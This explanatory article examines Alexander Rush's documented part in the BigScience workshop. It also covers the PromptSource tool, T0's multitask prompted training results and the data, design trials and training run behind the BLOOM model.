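# Alexander Rush's part in BigScience, T0 and BLOOM, and the case for open language-model research

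## What BigScience was and what Rush did in it

BigScience was a research workshop in which several hundred people, most of them volunteers, built language models in public between early 2021 and the summer of 2022. Hugging Face, a company that maintains open-source software for machine learning, coordinated the work. The workshop's products included PromptSource, a tool for writing instructions to language models; T0, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on a large collection of such instructions; and BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model trained on a French state supercomputer. Alexander "Sasha" Rush, then an associate professor at Cornell Tech in New York and a researcher at Hugging Face, is an author of the papers on all three. Those papers have dozens of authors, or hundreds in BLOOM's case, so authorship alone is weak evidence of what Rush did.

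### Language models, and who could study them in 2021

A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text. It treats the text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, define the probability of a whole sequence as a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

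For the text "the cat sat", with one token per word, the factors are the probability that a text starts with "the", the probability of "cat" after "the", and the probability of "sat" after "the cat". A system that can estimate these factors can also generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the end.

Modern language models make the estimate with a neural network. Claire Gardent, a researcher at the French national research organisation CNRS and a member of BigScience's steering committee, explained the training in CNRS News' *Bigscience* (2022). The network takes the first word of a sentence and predicts the second, then the third, and so on. After each wrong prediction, a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the network's weights, until the predictions become reliable. These weights are numbers, also called the model's parameters. The largest version of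 GPT-3, which the company OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first, long round of training on general text. Fine-tuning further adjusts the model's parameters on a smaller set of examples, usually of a particular task such as answering questions. GPT-3 popularised prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes a prompt that describes the task in ordinary language, and the model continues the text. A prompt may include a few worked examples. It is zero-shot if it includes none and the model has not been trained on examples of the task either. For instance, "Summarise this article in one sentence", followed by the article, is a zero-shot prompt for a model that has not been trained to summarise.

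Language models tended to perform better with more parameters, so the most interesting behaviour appeared in models that few researchers could afford to train. Most of the large models were also unavailable for download. According to Le Scao and colleagues, EleutherAI, an open research collective, was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience. They say one consequence of this concentration was that English dominated the training data. Companies sold or lent access to some models, but Gardent complained that they gave no information about the training or the data.

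In the T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tested how much GPT-3's answers depended on the wording of the prompt. They could query the model through OpenAI's commercial interface, but OpenAI did not disclose which of the models it sold there matched which model in its own paper. The team had to rely on an outside estimate that the model they tested was the 175-billion-parameter version.

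### How the workshop came about and how it ran

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. Both GENCI and IDRIS are public bodies. GENCI built Jean Zay, a supercomputer that serves CNRS, and IDRIS operates it. According to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) in *BigScience*, the three first asked what a machine with close to 2,700 graphics processors could do for artificial intelligence, and soon settled on training a language model of around 100 billion parameters. In February 2021 the group applied for 5 million processor hours, roughly eleven weeks of the whole machine at that size. Rush later told Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*, an interview for a Stanford course, that this was "a lot of money, not an intractable amount of money", and that the project had full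 access to the computer for about a year.

BigScience's first members were French laboratories and companies. After more than 200 people had joined, the organisers made it a year-long workshop so that newcomers from other countries and fields could join easily, according to BigScience's *Short history*. A launch event followed in May 2021 and a closing workshop in May 2022. BLOOM came out that July.

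Ten proposed working groups grew into 30. Some dealt with the model itself (architecture, tokenization, engineering, evaluation), others with data governance, law, carbon footprint, or language models for biomedical and historical texts. In its sign-up document, BigScience asked researchers, and professionals with relevant expertise, to join a group by adding their names to the group's list of members. Chairs coordinated the group, ran its decision-making, and had to do a bare-bones version of its task themselves if nobody else was active. Most discussion took place on Hugging Face's Slack channels and in shared documents, and all the chairs held a call every two weeks. Decisions were made by consensus.

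BigScience never became a legal entity, so people with jobs in industry could easily take part without a formal agreement between employers, but the project could not hire anyone or pay contributors. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, managed the programme, and the company often contributed its own resources when the need for consensus threatened a deadline. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without this support. Three of the seven authors worked at Hugging Face, which may have influenced their view, but Gardent, who did not work there, also credited the company with a significant part of the engineering. The organisers also concede that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model. Wider participation served other aims, chiefly to bring lawyers, social scientists and speakers of many languages into decisions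 that companies had been making alone.

How many people took part depends on the date and on what one counts.

| Date | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Sanh and colleagues | 600 researchers, 50 countries, more than 250 institutions | People in the project, with no criterion stated |
| October 2022 | Rush, speaking to Potts | "about a thousand people" | A spoken estimate of those working on it |
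| November 2022 | Le Scao and colleagues | Over 1,200 people; 38 countries | Everyone who registered and received access to the communication channels; no separate basis stated for the countries |
| December 2022 | Akiki and colleagues | 365 people | Those whose direct contribution to a released product the organisers could trace |
| December 2022 | Akiki and colleagues | 38 countries | Countries of residence of 308 traced contributors |

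The figure of 50 countries covers all 1,200 registrants, while the figure of 38 covers only where 308 contributors lived, so the drop does not show that people left. About three in ten registrants have a recorded contribution to something BigScience released. The number who helped is probably higher, since advice given in a meeting would not be recorded this way.

### Rush's part in the work

Before BigScience, Rush had already worked on text generation and open-source software, including OpenNMT, a library for machine translation, and "The Annotated Transformer", a widely read explanation, in working code, of the network design behind nearly all current language models. Rush joined Hugging Face in 2019, when it had perhaps ten to fifteen people. An archived version of Rush's homepage describes the job as part-time, alongside the Cornell post. On a 2026 version, Rush dates the job from 2019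 to 2024 and claims only to have "helped on early open-source LLM projects".

The most specific evidence is Appendix A of the T0 paper, where Sanh and colleagues set out who did what. Rush, they write, "helped develop the prompt templating language and tool, and co-managed paper writing". The tool is PromptSource, and the templating language is the notation in which contributors turned examples from existing datasets into prompts. The appendix names four other people as the project's leaders, the joint first authors:

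- Victor Sanh co-led the prompt engineering group, managed the collection of prompts and ran evaluation systems.
- Albert Webson chose the datasets, designed the ablation studies (experiments that vary one ingredient at a time), led the analysis and shared the management of the writing with Rush.
- Colin Raffel proposed the research direction and trained all the models.
- Stephen Bach co-led the group with Sanh, developed the prompting tool and its guidelines, and led the collection effort.

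Rush comes directly after these four and ahead of eight more people credited with particular jobs. This placement suggests a substantial supporting role, but it would be wrong to call Rush the originator of T0 or the person who trained it.

Rush is also listed last among the T0 authors, but this is not evidence that he led the project. In machine learning, the last place usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work, whereas the T0 team, "lacking a better metric", sorted authors by their contributions to the code. Taken literally, this rule would make Rush the author who contributed the least code, which is hard to reconcile with the credit he receives for helping to build the tool. The appendix does not explain how the team measured code contributions or whether the rule covered the final two names, Wolf and Rush. The project's public GitHub repositories, where participants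 made many of the technical decisions, are a better source for who wrote which part of the software.

Bach gave Rush more credit in conversation than Rush gets in the appendix. In Snorkel AI's *How a Brown professor sharpened and shrunk GPT-3*, Bach named Sanh, Webson, Raffel and "Sasha Rush" together as "the other lead contributors". This is good evidence that a close colleague thought Rush's part important. The appendix is a better guide to who led, because it separates the roles and was published under the names of some forty co-authors.

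Rush's part in BLOOM is less well documented. Le Scao and colleagues list Rush among 35 "major contributors", in random order after the first name. They define these as people without whom BLOOM would not have happened "and/or" people who spent more than 20% of their time, about a day a week, on BigScience as a whole. Work on PromptSource or T0 would count towards that 20%, so the label shows a serious commitment to the workshop but does not show that Rush worked on the 176-billion-parameter model itself.

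The only other category that lists Rush is prompt engineering, which covers everyone who wrote, edited or reviewed prompt templates and every author of the T0 and PromptSource papers. Rush would qualify on authorship alone. Rush is not listed under dataset, tokenization, architecture, engineering, evaluation or organisation. For finer detail, the BLOOM paper refers readers to the papers on the separate parts of the project, which leads back to the T0 appendix.

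BigScience's sign-up document lists "Sasha Rush" as a member of the groups on architecture and scaling, multilinguality, prompt engineering, retrieval and evaluation, and as chair of none. This is evidence only of interest, since adding a name required no work, and the prompt engineering list alone has more than a hundred names. The later lists are evidence of work. The BLOOM paper's architecture category required people to have run experiments to help choose the design or to have written one of the related papers, and Rush is not in it.

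Who is listed as an author depends on each project's criteria. The T0 team gave co-authorship to people who had contributed prompts for at least three datasets, while the BLOOM team used broader categories. Other scientists might have chosen different criteria. In *Intellectual contributions meriting authorship*, Patience, Galli and colleagues (2019) asked nearly 6,000 highly cited authors which research activities deserve authorship, and the answers varied widely even within one discipline and level of experience.

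Rush shares the name Sasha with Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, which makes the documents easy to misread. She is also a major contributor to BLOOM, listed four places before him in the shuffled list. Luccioni is the Sasha who co-chaired the carbon footprint group and appears in the dataset and evaluation categories. The T0 paper also thanks her for advice on datasets with potentially harmful content.

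Rush told Potts in October 2022 that day-to-day work at Hugging Face involved sitting in with teams, advising on what a paper should include and which experiments to run, and acting as an intermediary between the company's open-source and research sides. "My biggest value-add is to help organize presentation of work", Rush said. This matches the credit for co-managing the writing, but Rush was describing the job in general, not BigScience, so the account doesn't establish which T0 experiments Rush helped choose.

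Rush spoke about BigScience as "a participant" and reported lacking the expertise for the engineering needed to train BLOOM. Rush also said of the discussions about who owns and governs training data, "I don't want to take any credit for this because I wasn't really involved." These disclaimers are more credible than claims of credit would be, because people tend to remember their own work flatteringly. The BLOOM paper also supports them, since its dataset and engineering lists don't include Rush's name.

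## PromptSource and the T0 experiments

Before the T0 project, Rush had tried to measure how much prompts help. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) compared two ways of fine-tuning the same 355-million-parameter model to classify text. The usual way adds a new output layer, called a head, which has to learn from the training examples what each class means. The alternative wraps the text in a prompt that ends in a blank and trains the model to fill the blank with a word such as "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on increasing amounts of data, starting at ten examples, and ran each experiment four times, for 1,892 training runs in all.

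They then measured how many more examples the head needed to reach the same accuracy. If n(a) is the number of examples a method needs to reach accuracy a, and both methods cover the range from a₁ to a₂, the average advantage of the prompt is

1/(a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [n_head(a) − n_prompt(a)] da, taken from a₁ to a₂

The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a dataset of nearly 393,000 sentence pairs. It was worth about 750 on a set of yes-or-no questions and about 280 on RTE, a small dataset. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt hurt performance about as much as losing 420 examples. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of prompting because they use the best of several prompts for each task.

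A control experiment replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so that the model had to learn what each name stood for. The prompt kept nearly all its advantage on MNLI but lost most of it on CB, which has only 250 examples, so meaningful answer words helped mainly when data were scarce. The choice between sensible prompts usually mattered less than random variation between training runs, but all these models had at least ten examples of the task to learn from. Wording can matter a great deal for a zero-shot model, which has no examples.

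### PromptSource and the Public Pool of Prompts

The BigScience group wanted to train one model on many tasks written as prompts. This required thousands of prompts, written by many people in a single format. PromptSource, whose templating language Rush helped develop, supplied the format and a place to write and check the prompts.

*PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) treats a prompt as a function that turns one dataset example into an input and a target answer in ordinary language. Writing a prompt is therefore closer to programming than to labelling data. The team had contributors write these functions in Jinja, a templating language made for web pages, in which they write plain text and mark where data should go. Earlier projects had used Python, but Python code can do anything, so other researchers would have had trouble working out how a given program built its prompts,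 let alone altering thousands of them automatically. A menu of fixed rules would have been easy to analyse, but the team could not list enough kinds of rule to cover all the datasets.

One example is natural language inference, a task that recurs throughout the T0 experiments. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), leaves it open (neutral) or rules it out (contradiction). The datasets store these answers as 0, 1 and 2.

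| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | the shop closes at noon on Sundays |
| Hypothesis | the shop is open at three on Sundays |
| Label | 2 |
| Input template | `If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}?` |
| Target template | the entry for the label in the list 0 = yes, 1 = maybe, 2 = no |
| Resulting input | If the shop closes at noon on Sundays is true, is it also true that the shop is open at three on Sundays? |
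| Resulting target | no |

The English is a little clumsy, but the same template now works for every example in the dataset. Authors could also add a condition so that the tool skips examples a template doesn't fit, or have it pick one of several correct answers. A separate list of valid answers made scoring easier later.

Each time an author saved a template, the tool displayed the result beside it, and the author could scroll through many examples to look for mistakes. Authors also recorded where the prompt came from, which metrics suited it and whether it expressed the dataset's original task. Some prompts deliberately changed the task. For example, a prompt for a question-answering dataset could give the answer and ask for a plausible question.

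Every prompt then went through automatic tests and a review by other contributors. Two good prompts for the same dataset may have nothing in common, so the group could not check quality by measuring agreement between annotators, as reviewers can with ordinary labels. It wrote guidelines instead. These required tasks that a non-specialist adult could understand, forbade pure code, and allowed only the answer in the target, without padding such as "The answer is". They also encouraged contributors to list the possible answers in some prompts, because prompts without them had tended to do worse in early tests. Contributors were otherwise free to be inventive, and the group asked for five to ten varied prompts per dataset.

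The result was the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3. Sanh and colleagues count 2,073 English prompts for 177 datasets, written by 36 contributors from 24 institutions in 8 countries. Bach and colleagues report 2,052 prompts, 170 datasets and almost 50 contributors as of January 2022. The figures probably differ because the collection was changing and was counted at different times.

### The question and the design of T0

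An influential explanation of GPT-3's zero-shot ability was that the model had learned many tasks implicitly by predicting web text that contained them. Forums, for example, contain questions followed by answers, and some websites list trivia questions with their solutions. Sanh and colleagues asked whether training a model explicitly on many tasks could produce the same ability. They tested the model on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on.

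The BigScience team started from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Google's researchers had first trained T5 to restore missing pieces of text, then trained this version, called T5+LM in the T0 paper, on ordinary next-word prediction. The BigScience team fine-tuned it on prompts from 39 datasets to make the correct target more probable given the input. They capped the influence of the largest datasets to keep them from dominating the training. T5+LM without this fine-tuning served as the baseline, so the comparison isolates the effect of multitask prompted training.

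Four types of task stayed out of training altogether:

- natural language inference, tested on RTE, CB and the three rounds of a harder dataset called ANLI
- coreference resolution, which means working out what a word such as "it" refers to, tested on WSC and Winogrande
- sentence completion, or choosing the likeliest continuation, tested on COPA, Story Cloze and HellaSwag
- word sense disambiguation, tested on WiC

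Leaving out whole types is stricter than leaving out single datasets, since training on one entailment dataset helps a model with another. The borders between types are still a matter of judgement. T0's training included paraphrase identification, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and some researchers consider this too close to inference. Sanh and colleagues reply that two sentences are paraphrases only if each implies the other. One of them read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailment pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cite an earlier finding that training on paraphrases first makes a model worse at RTE. These arguments are reasonable, but training a version of T0 without paraphrases would have settled the question.

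For multiple-choice questions, the team computed the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer and took the most probable one. For each dataset they reported the median accuracy over all its prompts, and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) as a measure of sensitivity to wording. They never picked the best prompt by its score, because that would have required labelled examples of the task and the test would no longer have been zero-shot.

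### What the training achieved

T0 matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets, at about a sixteenth of the size of the largest. On RTE, a yes-or-no task, the median score rose from 51.81% for T5+LM, barely better than chance, to 81.23% for T0. If anything, the comparison with GPT-3 understates T0's performance, because OpenAI had published a single score per dataset, which Sanh and colleagues believe came from the best prompt it could find, while T0's score is a median across prompts.

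They checked this on RTE by giving GPT-3 the same ten prompts as T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt that OpenAI had used, below the published 63.5%, and a median of 52.96% with the other nine. So its zero-shot accuracy on this dataset depended heavily on one wording. The team concluded that T0 "could be more robust", and one dataset can't support a much stronger claim.

The gains varied widely. The table gives median accuracy by the average number of prompts per training dataset, with T5+LM in the zero column and T0 in the last. The team trained the two models in between for this comparison.

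| Dataset | 0 prompts | 1 prompt | 5.7 prompts | 8.03 prompts (T0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.81 | 79.24 | 74.91 | 81.23 |
| CB | 33.93 | 50.89 | 64.29 | 78.57 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.85 | 40.05 | 43.20 | 44.70 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 32.90 | 38.20 | 38.60 | 39.40 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.75 | 39.33 | 38.58 | 42.42 |
| WSC | 57.69 | 56.25 | 63.46 | 64.42 |
| Winogrande | 50.71 | 57.22 | 58.80 | 60.46 |
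| COPA | 55.00 | 87.50 | 91.69 | 90.79 |
| Story Cloze | 48.85 | 93.00 | 95.88 | 94.71 |
| HellaSwag | 27.73 | 33.27 | 35.20 | 33.65 |
| WiC | 50.24 | 54.94 | 54.94 | 57.21 |

T0 beat GPT-3 on ANLI but still answered more than half the questions wrong. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33%. Sanh and colleagues also acknowledge that T0 remained well behind models fine-tuned on the task.

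Most of the improvement came with the first prompt. The average of the eleven medians is 43.2 with no prompted training, 57.3 with one prompt per dataset, 60.0 with 5.7 prompts and 62.5 with 8.03. The first prompt adds the multitask training itself, and the later steps add only variety, which helped much less. From one prompt to 5.7, the median rose on eight datasets and the spread narrowed on seven. The last step added prompts that change the original task, such as writing a question for a given answer. The paper reports that nine medians rose at this step, but its table shows eight.

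### More datasets, and a claim that does not hold

The team also trained two more versions of T0 on more datasets. T0+ added ten datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, for a total of 49, and T0++ added six more from the SuperGLUE benchmark. Of the four held-out task types, only natural language inference stayed entirely out of training for all three models, so the team compared the models on its five datasets. According to the paper's text, the median score on all five rose from T0 to T0+, but the results table in the appendix contradicts this.

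| Dataset | T0 (39 datasets) | T0+ (49) | T0++ (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 81.23 | 64.98 | 84.84 |
| CB | 78.57 | 71.43 | 83.93 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 44.70 | 45.80 | 49.80 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 39.40 | 41.10 | 44.50 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 42.42 | 41.17 | 46.42 |

Three of the five medians fell, and on RTE the drop erased more than half of T0's gain over T5+LM. The mean scores for RTE and CB also fell sharply, so a copying error is unlikely. Sanh and colleagues repeated the claim in the version they published at ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. T0++ did beat T0 on all five datasets, but the improvement was not steady. With only one model trained on each mixture of datasets, it is hard to tell whether the dip at T0+ came from the added datasets or from chance. The spread between prompts did not shrink reliably either, as Sanh and colleagues point out.

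A similar problem affects their results on BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks contributed by many researchers. On 13 of the 14 tasks they tried, at least one T0 model beat Google's baseline models, the largest of which had 68 billion parameters. In their table, T0++ did better than T0+, and T0+ better than T0, on only 6 of the 14 tasks, though they write that this order holds in most cases. On a task about deducing the order of objects, accuracy fell from 55.4% for T0 to 43.6% for T0++.

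### Where T0 failed, and what it may have seen before

T0 scored below GPT-3 on two datasets, Winogrande and HellaSwag. HellaSwag offers four ways to continue a passage, so T0's 33.65% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The team suspected the instructions in the prompts, because a task that only involves continuing a text doesn't need explaining, and an explanation may get in the way. When they removed the instructions, the HellaSwag score rose to 57.93%, but the Winogrande score changed little. The higher HellaSwag score helps explain the original result but shouldn't replace it, because the team changed the prompt after seeing the score, which their rules for the main test didn't allow.

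The count of eleven also leaves out a weak result on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which OpenAI had grouped with sentence completion. T0 scored 18.7% on the standard version and 40.5% under conditions close to OpenAI's, against 72.5% for a GPT-3 model of similar size. Sanh and colleagues excluded LAMBADA because it asks for a free answer instead of a choice, and because OpenAI estimated that 57% of the test examples were in GPT-3's training data. Both reasons are fair, but the "9 of 11" result still depends partly on which datasets are counted.

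The same worry about training data applies to T0, which could have remembered answers instead of working them out if T5's pretraining text contained the test questions. The team searched that text for 16-token stretches of the test examples and inspected the matches by hand. They found matches for 9.12% of HellaSwag examples and 5.2% of RTE hypotheses. The RTE matches were mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". The team also found about a third of the premises in the ANLI sample, but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses, and a premise is little help without its hypothesis.

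Overlap on this scale cannot explain the main result. T5+LM was trained on the same text and still scored near chance on RTE, and HellaSwag, which had the most worrying overlap, was one of the datasets on which T0 performed worst.

T0 was also limited to English and could not handle code. The team had kept datasets built from social media and forums out of the training mixture, but T0++ still answered "yes" when they asked whether vaccines cause autism and whether the earth is flat.

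### Google's parallel experiment

A Google team had the same idea at almost the same time. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) called the method instruction tuning and their model FLAN. It was a decoder-only model, like GPT-3, and had 137 billion parameters. They used 62 datasets with ten templates each, and trained a separate model for every type of task they wanted to test. They were stricter than the BigScience team in removing paraphrase datasets from training before testing inference. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when scored with the template that did best on development data, a selection method the T0 team had ruled out for its own scores.

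T0 did better than FLAN on RTE and CB, about as well on COPA and Story Cloze, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande. This was a strong result for a model less than a tenth of FLAN's size. Sanh and colleagues also report that T0++ beat FLAN on COPA, but COPA was in T0++'s training data, so the comparison is not zero-shot.

The two teams got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues repeated their training at five sizes and found that it helped at 68 and 137 billion parameters but made models of 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks. They suggested that learning some forty tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn to follow instructions in general. T0, at 11 billion parameters, is only slightly larger than the biggest model that got worse, and the BigScience team reported gains even at 3 billion.

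The T0 results table has no scores for the 3-billion-parameter model before prompted training, so its gain can't be measured directly. The 3-billion T0 was clearly ahead of the 11-billion model without prompted training, which should be a tougher comparison, on five datasets (RTE, CB, WSC, COPA and Story Cloze) and within a point of it on the other six. This shows that prompted training need not ruin a small model, but the benefit was uneven.

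Sanh and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. T5 had learned by restoring missing text, which earlier studies had found to be much more effective pretraining than next-word prediction alone. The P3 prompts were also more varied in length and style. In one, the user poses as a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two questions. Variety might also explain why extra prompts helped T0 but made almost no difference to FLAN. Neither team tested these explanations, though, and the models differed in architecture, pretraining and prompts at once. Given T0's results, the capacity explanation looks doubtful as a general rule, but it could still be right for models built like FLAN.

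The T0 experiments also did not show why prompts work. Wei and colleagues found that models trained without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset, did substantially worse on new tasks, so the instructions contributed something. Sanh and colleagues claimed only that prompts are a practical format for training on many tasks, and that such training carries over to new ones. They did not conclude that a model understands a prompt as a person would.

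### Later use

Google's name for the method, "instruction tuning", became the common one. The BigScience team gives it as another name for multitask prompted training in *t-zero*, the code repository for T0. BigScience later built a multilingual prompt mixture, xP3, for BLOOMZ and a related family of models described in its *mt0-base*. Other researchers used PromptSource's prompts for testing as well as training. *Anchor Points* (2023), a study of how to evaluate models with fewer examples, took its zero-shot prompts at random from the collection. T0++ was still being downloaded in July 2026, when its Hugging Face page, maintained by BigScience, listed 30,910 downloads over the previous month, though some may have been automated.

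## BLOOM: building a 176-billion-parameter model in public

The BigScience team could compare T0 with a baseline. It had only enough computer time to train a model of BLOOM's size once, so nobody can compare BLOOM with a version that used other data or another design. Completing BLOOM showed that a largely volunteer collaboration, with a public grant and a company's support, could build a model the size of GPT-3 in the open, but not which decisions helped or hurt. The evidence on those decisions comes mostly from much smaller trials.

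### Choosing the languages and collecting the text

Developers often collect multilingual text by downloading web pages in bulk and using software to identify the language. If none of them speaks the language, they may not notice when the text is mislabelled or meaningless. BigScience therefore based its choice of languages on who could check the text. According to Le Scao and colleagues, the project started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, it added other Niger-Congo languages to Swahili, and other Indic languages to Hindi and Urdu. Any group of three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to select the sources and guide the processing.

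The resulting corpus, ROOTS, has 498 datasets in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team assembled it. About 62% of the text came from sources that participants had picked and documented. They entered 252 of these in a shared catalogue, partly at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. They also proposed websites to widen the geographical range. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web text. The team included it because other large models relied on web crawls, so leaving out crawled text would have made comparisons harder, and because the chosen sources fell about a third short of what the computing budget called for.

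OSCAR contained spam, pornographic advertising and pages generated for search engines. To find this text, the team looked for signs such as heavy repetition or a lack of common grammatical words, and asked native speakers to set the cutoff for each sign in their language. A visual tool showed them which documents a cutoff would remove. The filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents but 48.8% of the Bengali ones. Contributors also kept their lists of flagged words narrow, to target pornographic spam rather than sexuality in general. Le Scao and colleagues cite an earlier corpus whose block list also suppressed LGBTQ+ and African American English text.

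Because of a bug, the team kept only the GitHub code released under the GPL, a family of open-source licences.

Fluent speakers could improve the selection, but they could not create text that was not there. The amounts differ enormously:

| Language or group | Text in ROOTS | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 GB | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 GB | 16% |
| French | 208 GB | 13% |
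| Spanish | 175 GB | 11% |
| 13 programming languages | 175 GB | 11% |
| Arabic | 75 GB | 4.6% |
| Hindi | 25 GB | 1.5% |
| 21 Niger-Congo languages together | 0.43 GB | 0.03% |

ROOTS contains over 1,100 times as much English text as text in all its Niger-Congo languages combined, and more than half of the Niger-Congo text is Swahili. Chitumbuka has 170 kilobytes, less text than a short novel. The corpus includes 46 languages, but that number is therefore a poor guide to how many BLOOM handles well.

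### Trials with small models

BigScience did not have enough computing time to test designs at full size. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead trained a series of models with 1.3 billion parameters and compared their average zero-shot accuracy on 27 English tasks, where random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Design choice | Average accuracy |
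|---|---|
| How the model represents word order | ALiBi 43.70; learned 41.71; rotary 41.46; none 41.23 |
| Activation function | SwiGLU 42.95; GELU 42.79 |
| Extra normalisation after the first layer | without 43.46; with 42.24 |
| Training languages | English only 41.72; 13 languages 38.55 |

The rows used different training data or lengths, so numbers are comparable only within a row. The clearest gain came from ALiBi, which BLOOM uses. It weakens the connection between two tokens as the distance between them grows. The group chose GELU as the activation function, a simple formula inside each layer, because SwiGLU seemed slower. They later found that the slowdown came from a layer size that suited the processors badly, and recommended SwiGLU for future models.

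Training on 13 languages lowered the small model's English score by 3.2 points, more than a third of its margin over guessing. Larger models handled many languages better. In a separate set of trials, models below a billion parameters got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, while the largest, at about 6 billion, kept improving in every language. This was encouraging for a 176-billion-parameter model, but applying the result at that size was still an extrapolation. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge later evidence that models change qualitatively above 6.7 billion parameters, which casts doubt on how far the results from 1.3-billion-parameter models apply to larger ones.

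### The unstable trials and the final run

The team also ran trials at 104 billion parameters on an older type of processor, but training repeatedly diverged, meaning that the model's errors grew and never came back down. Changing several training settings did not help.

Le Scao and colleagues suspect that the number format was the cause. The trials stored most numbers in float16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent anything above about 65,500, so a large intermediate result can overflow and ruin the calculation. The newer A100 processors also support bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which gives up some precision to cover the same range as the standard 32-bit format. The team switched to bfloat16 for the final run, kept the most sensitive operations in 32 bits, and reports that this solved the problem.

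The extra normalisation in the table above had made training noticeably more stable in the 104-billion-parameter trials, and the team kept it in BLOOM even though it reduced accuracy. They concede that bfloat16 may have made it unnecessary, but nobody can tell whether it did, because the only full-size run used both.

BigScience started that run on 11 March 2022. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM's weights alone take up 352 GB, and one A100 processor has 80 GB of memory. The team therefore divided the work among 384 of them by placing different layers on different processors, splitting individual layers across several processors, and running copies of the whole arrangement on different slices of the data. One or two processors failed in an average week, but spare machines took over, and the team saved the model every three hours. The training error jumped only once, and the model soon recovered.

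The reported computing time gives the length of the run:

1,082,990 GPU-hours ÷ 384 GPUs ≈ 2,820 hours ≈ 117 days

This is somewhat longer than the "about 3.5 months" in the BLOOM paper. The total may include the 32 processors held in reserve, since dividing it by all 416 processors gives 108 days.

The training run used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that it emitted 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 70 tonnes for OPT, Meta's model of similar size. OPT used less electricity, but BLOOM was trained in France, where the grid is largely nuclear. The estimate for BLOOM rises to 81 tonnes when it includes the manufacture of the equipment and its idle time.

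### Too little text for its size

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens. Under a scaling law from 2020, BigScience would have trained a model of up to 392 billion parameters on only 165 billion tokens. The architecture group wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the smaller languages would get a reasonable amount, which reduced the model to between 160 and 200 billion parameters.

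Even this was too large, according to research that came out during the run. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat one four times its size that had used the same computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. For BLOOM the figure is

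366 billion tokens ÷ 176 billion parameters ≈ 2.1 tokens per parameter

or about a tenth of the recommendation. This was normal for its generation, since GPT-3 had 1.7. At 20 tokens per parameter, BLOOM would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times what ROOTS contained. For the same budget, the new law favoured a model of about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues replied that they would have struggled to follow this advice even with hindsight, because ROOTS was too small and good multilingual text was scarce.

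In response, the team trained BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text after one pass through the roughly 341 billion tokens in ROOTS. This raised the ratio of training tokens to parameters only slightly, from 1.9 to 2.1.

Rush later helped to study what such repetition is worth. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters with varying amounts of repeated text. They found that up to four passes over the same text did almost as well as the same number of new tokens. For one model of 8.7 billion parameters, four passes raised the error on unseen text by only 0.5%. Their formula for the value of repeated data is

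D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. From the experiments, they estimated that the constant R\* is about 15. Returns fall quickly beyond about 16 passes. They also found that up to half of the training data could be computer code without harming performance on language tasks.

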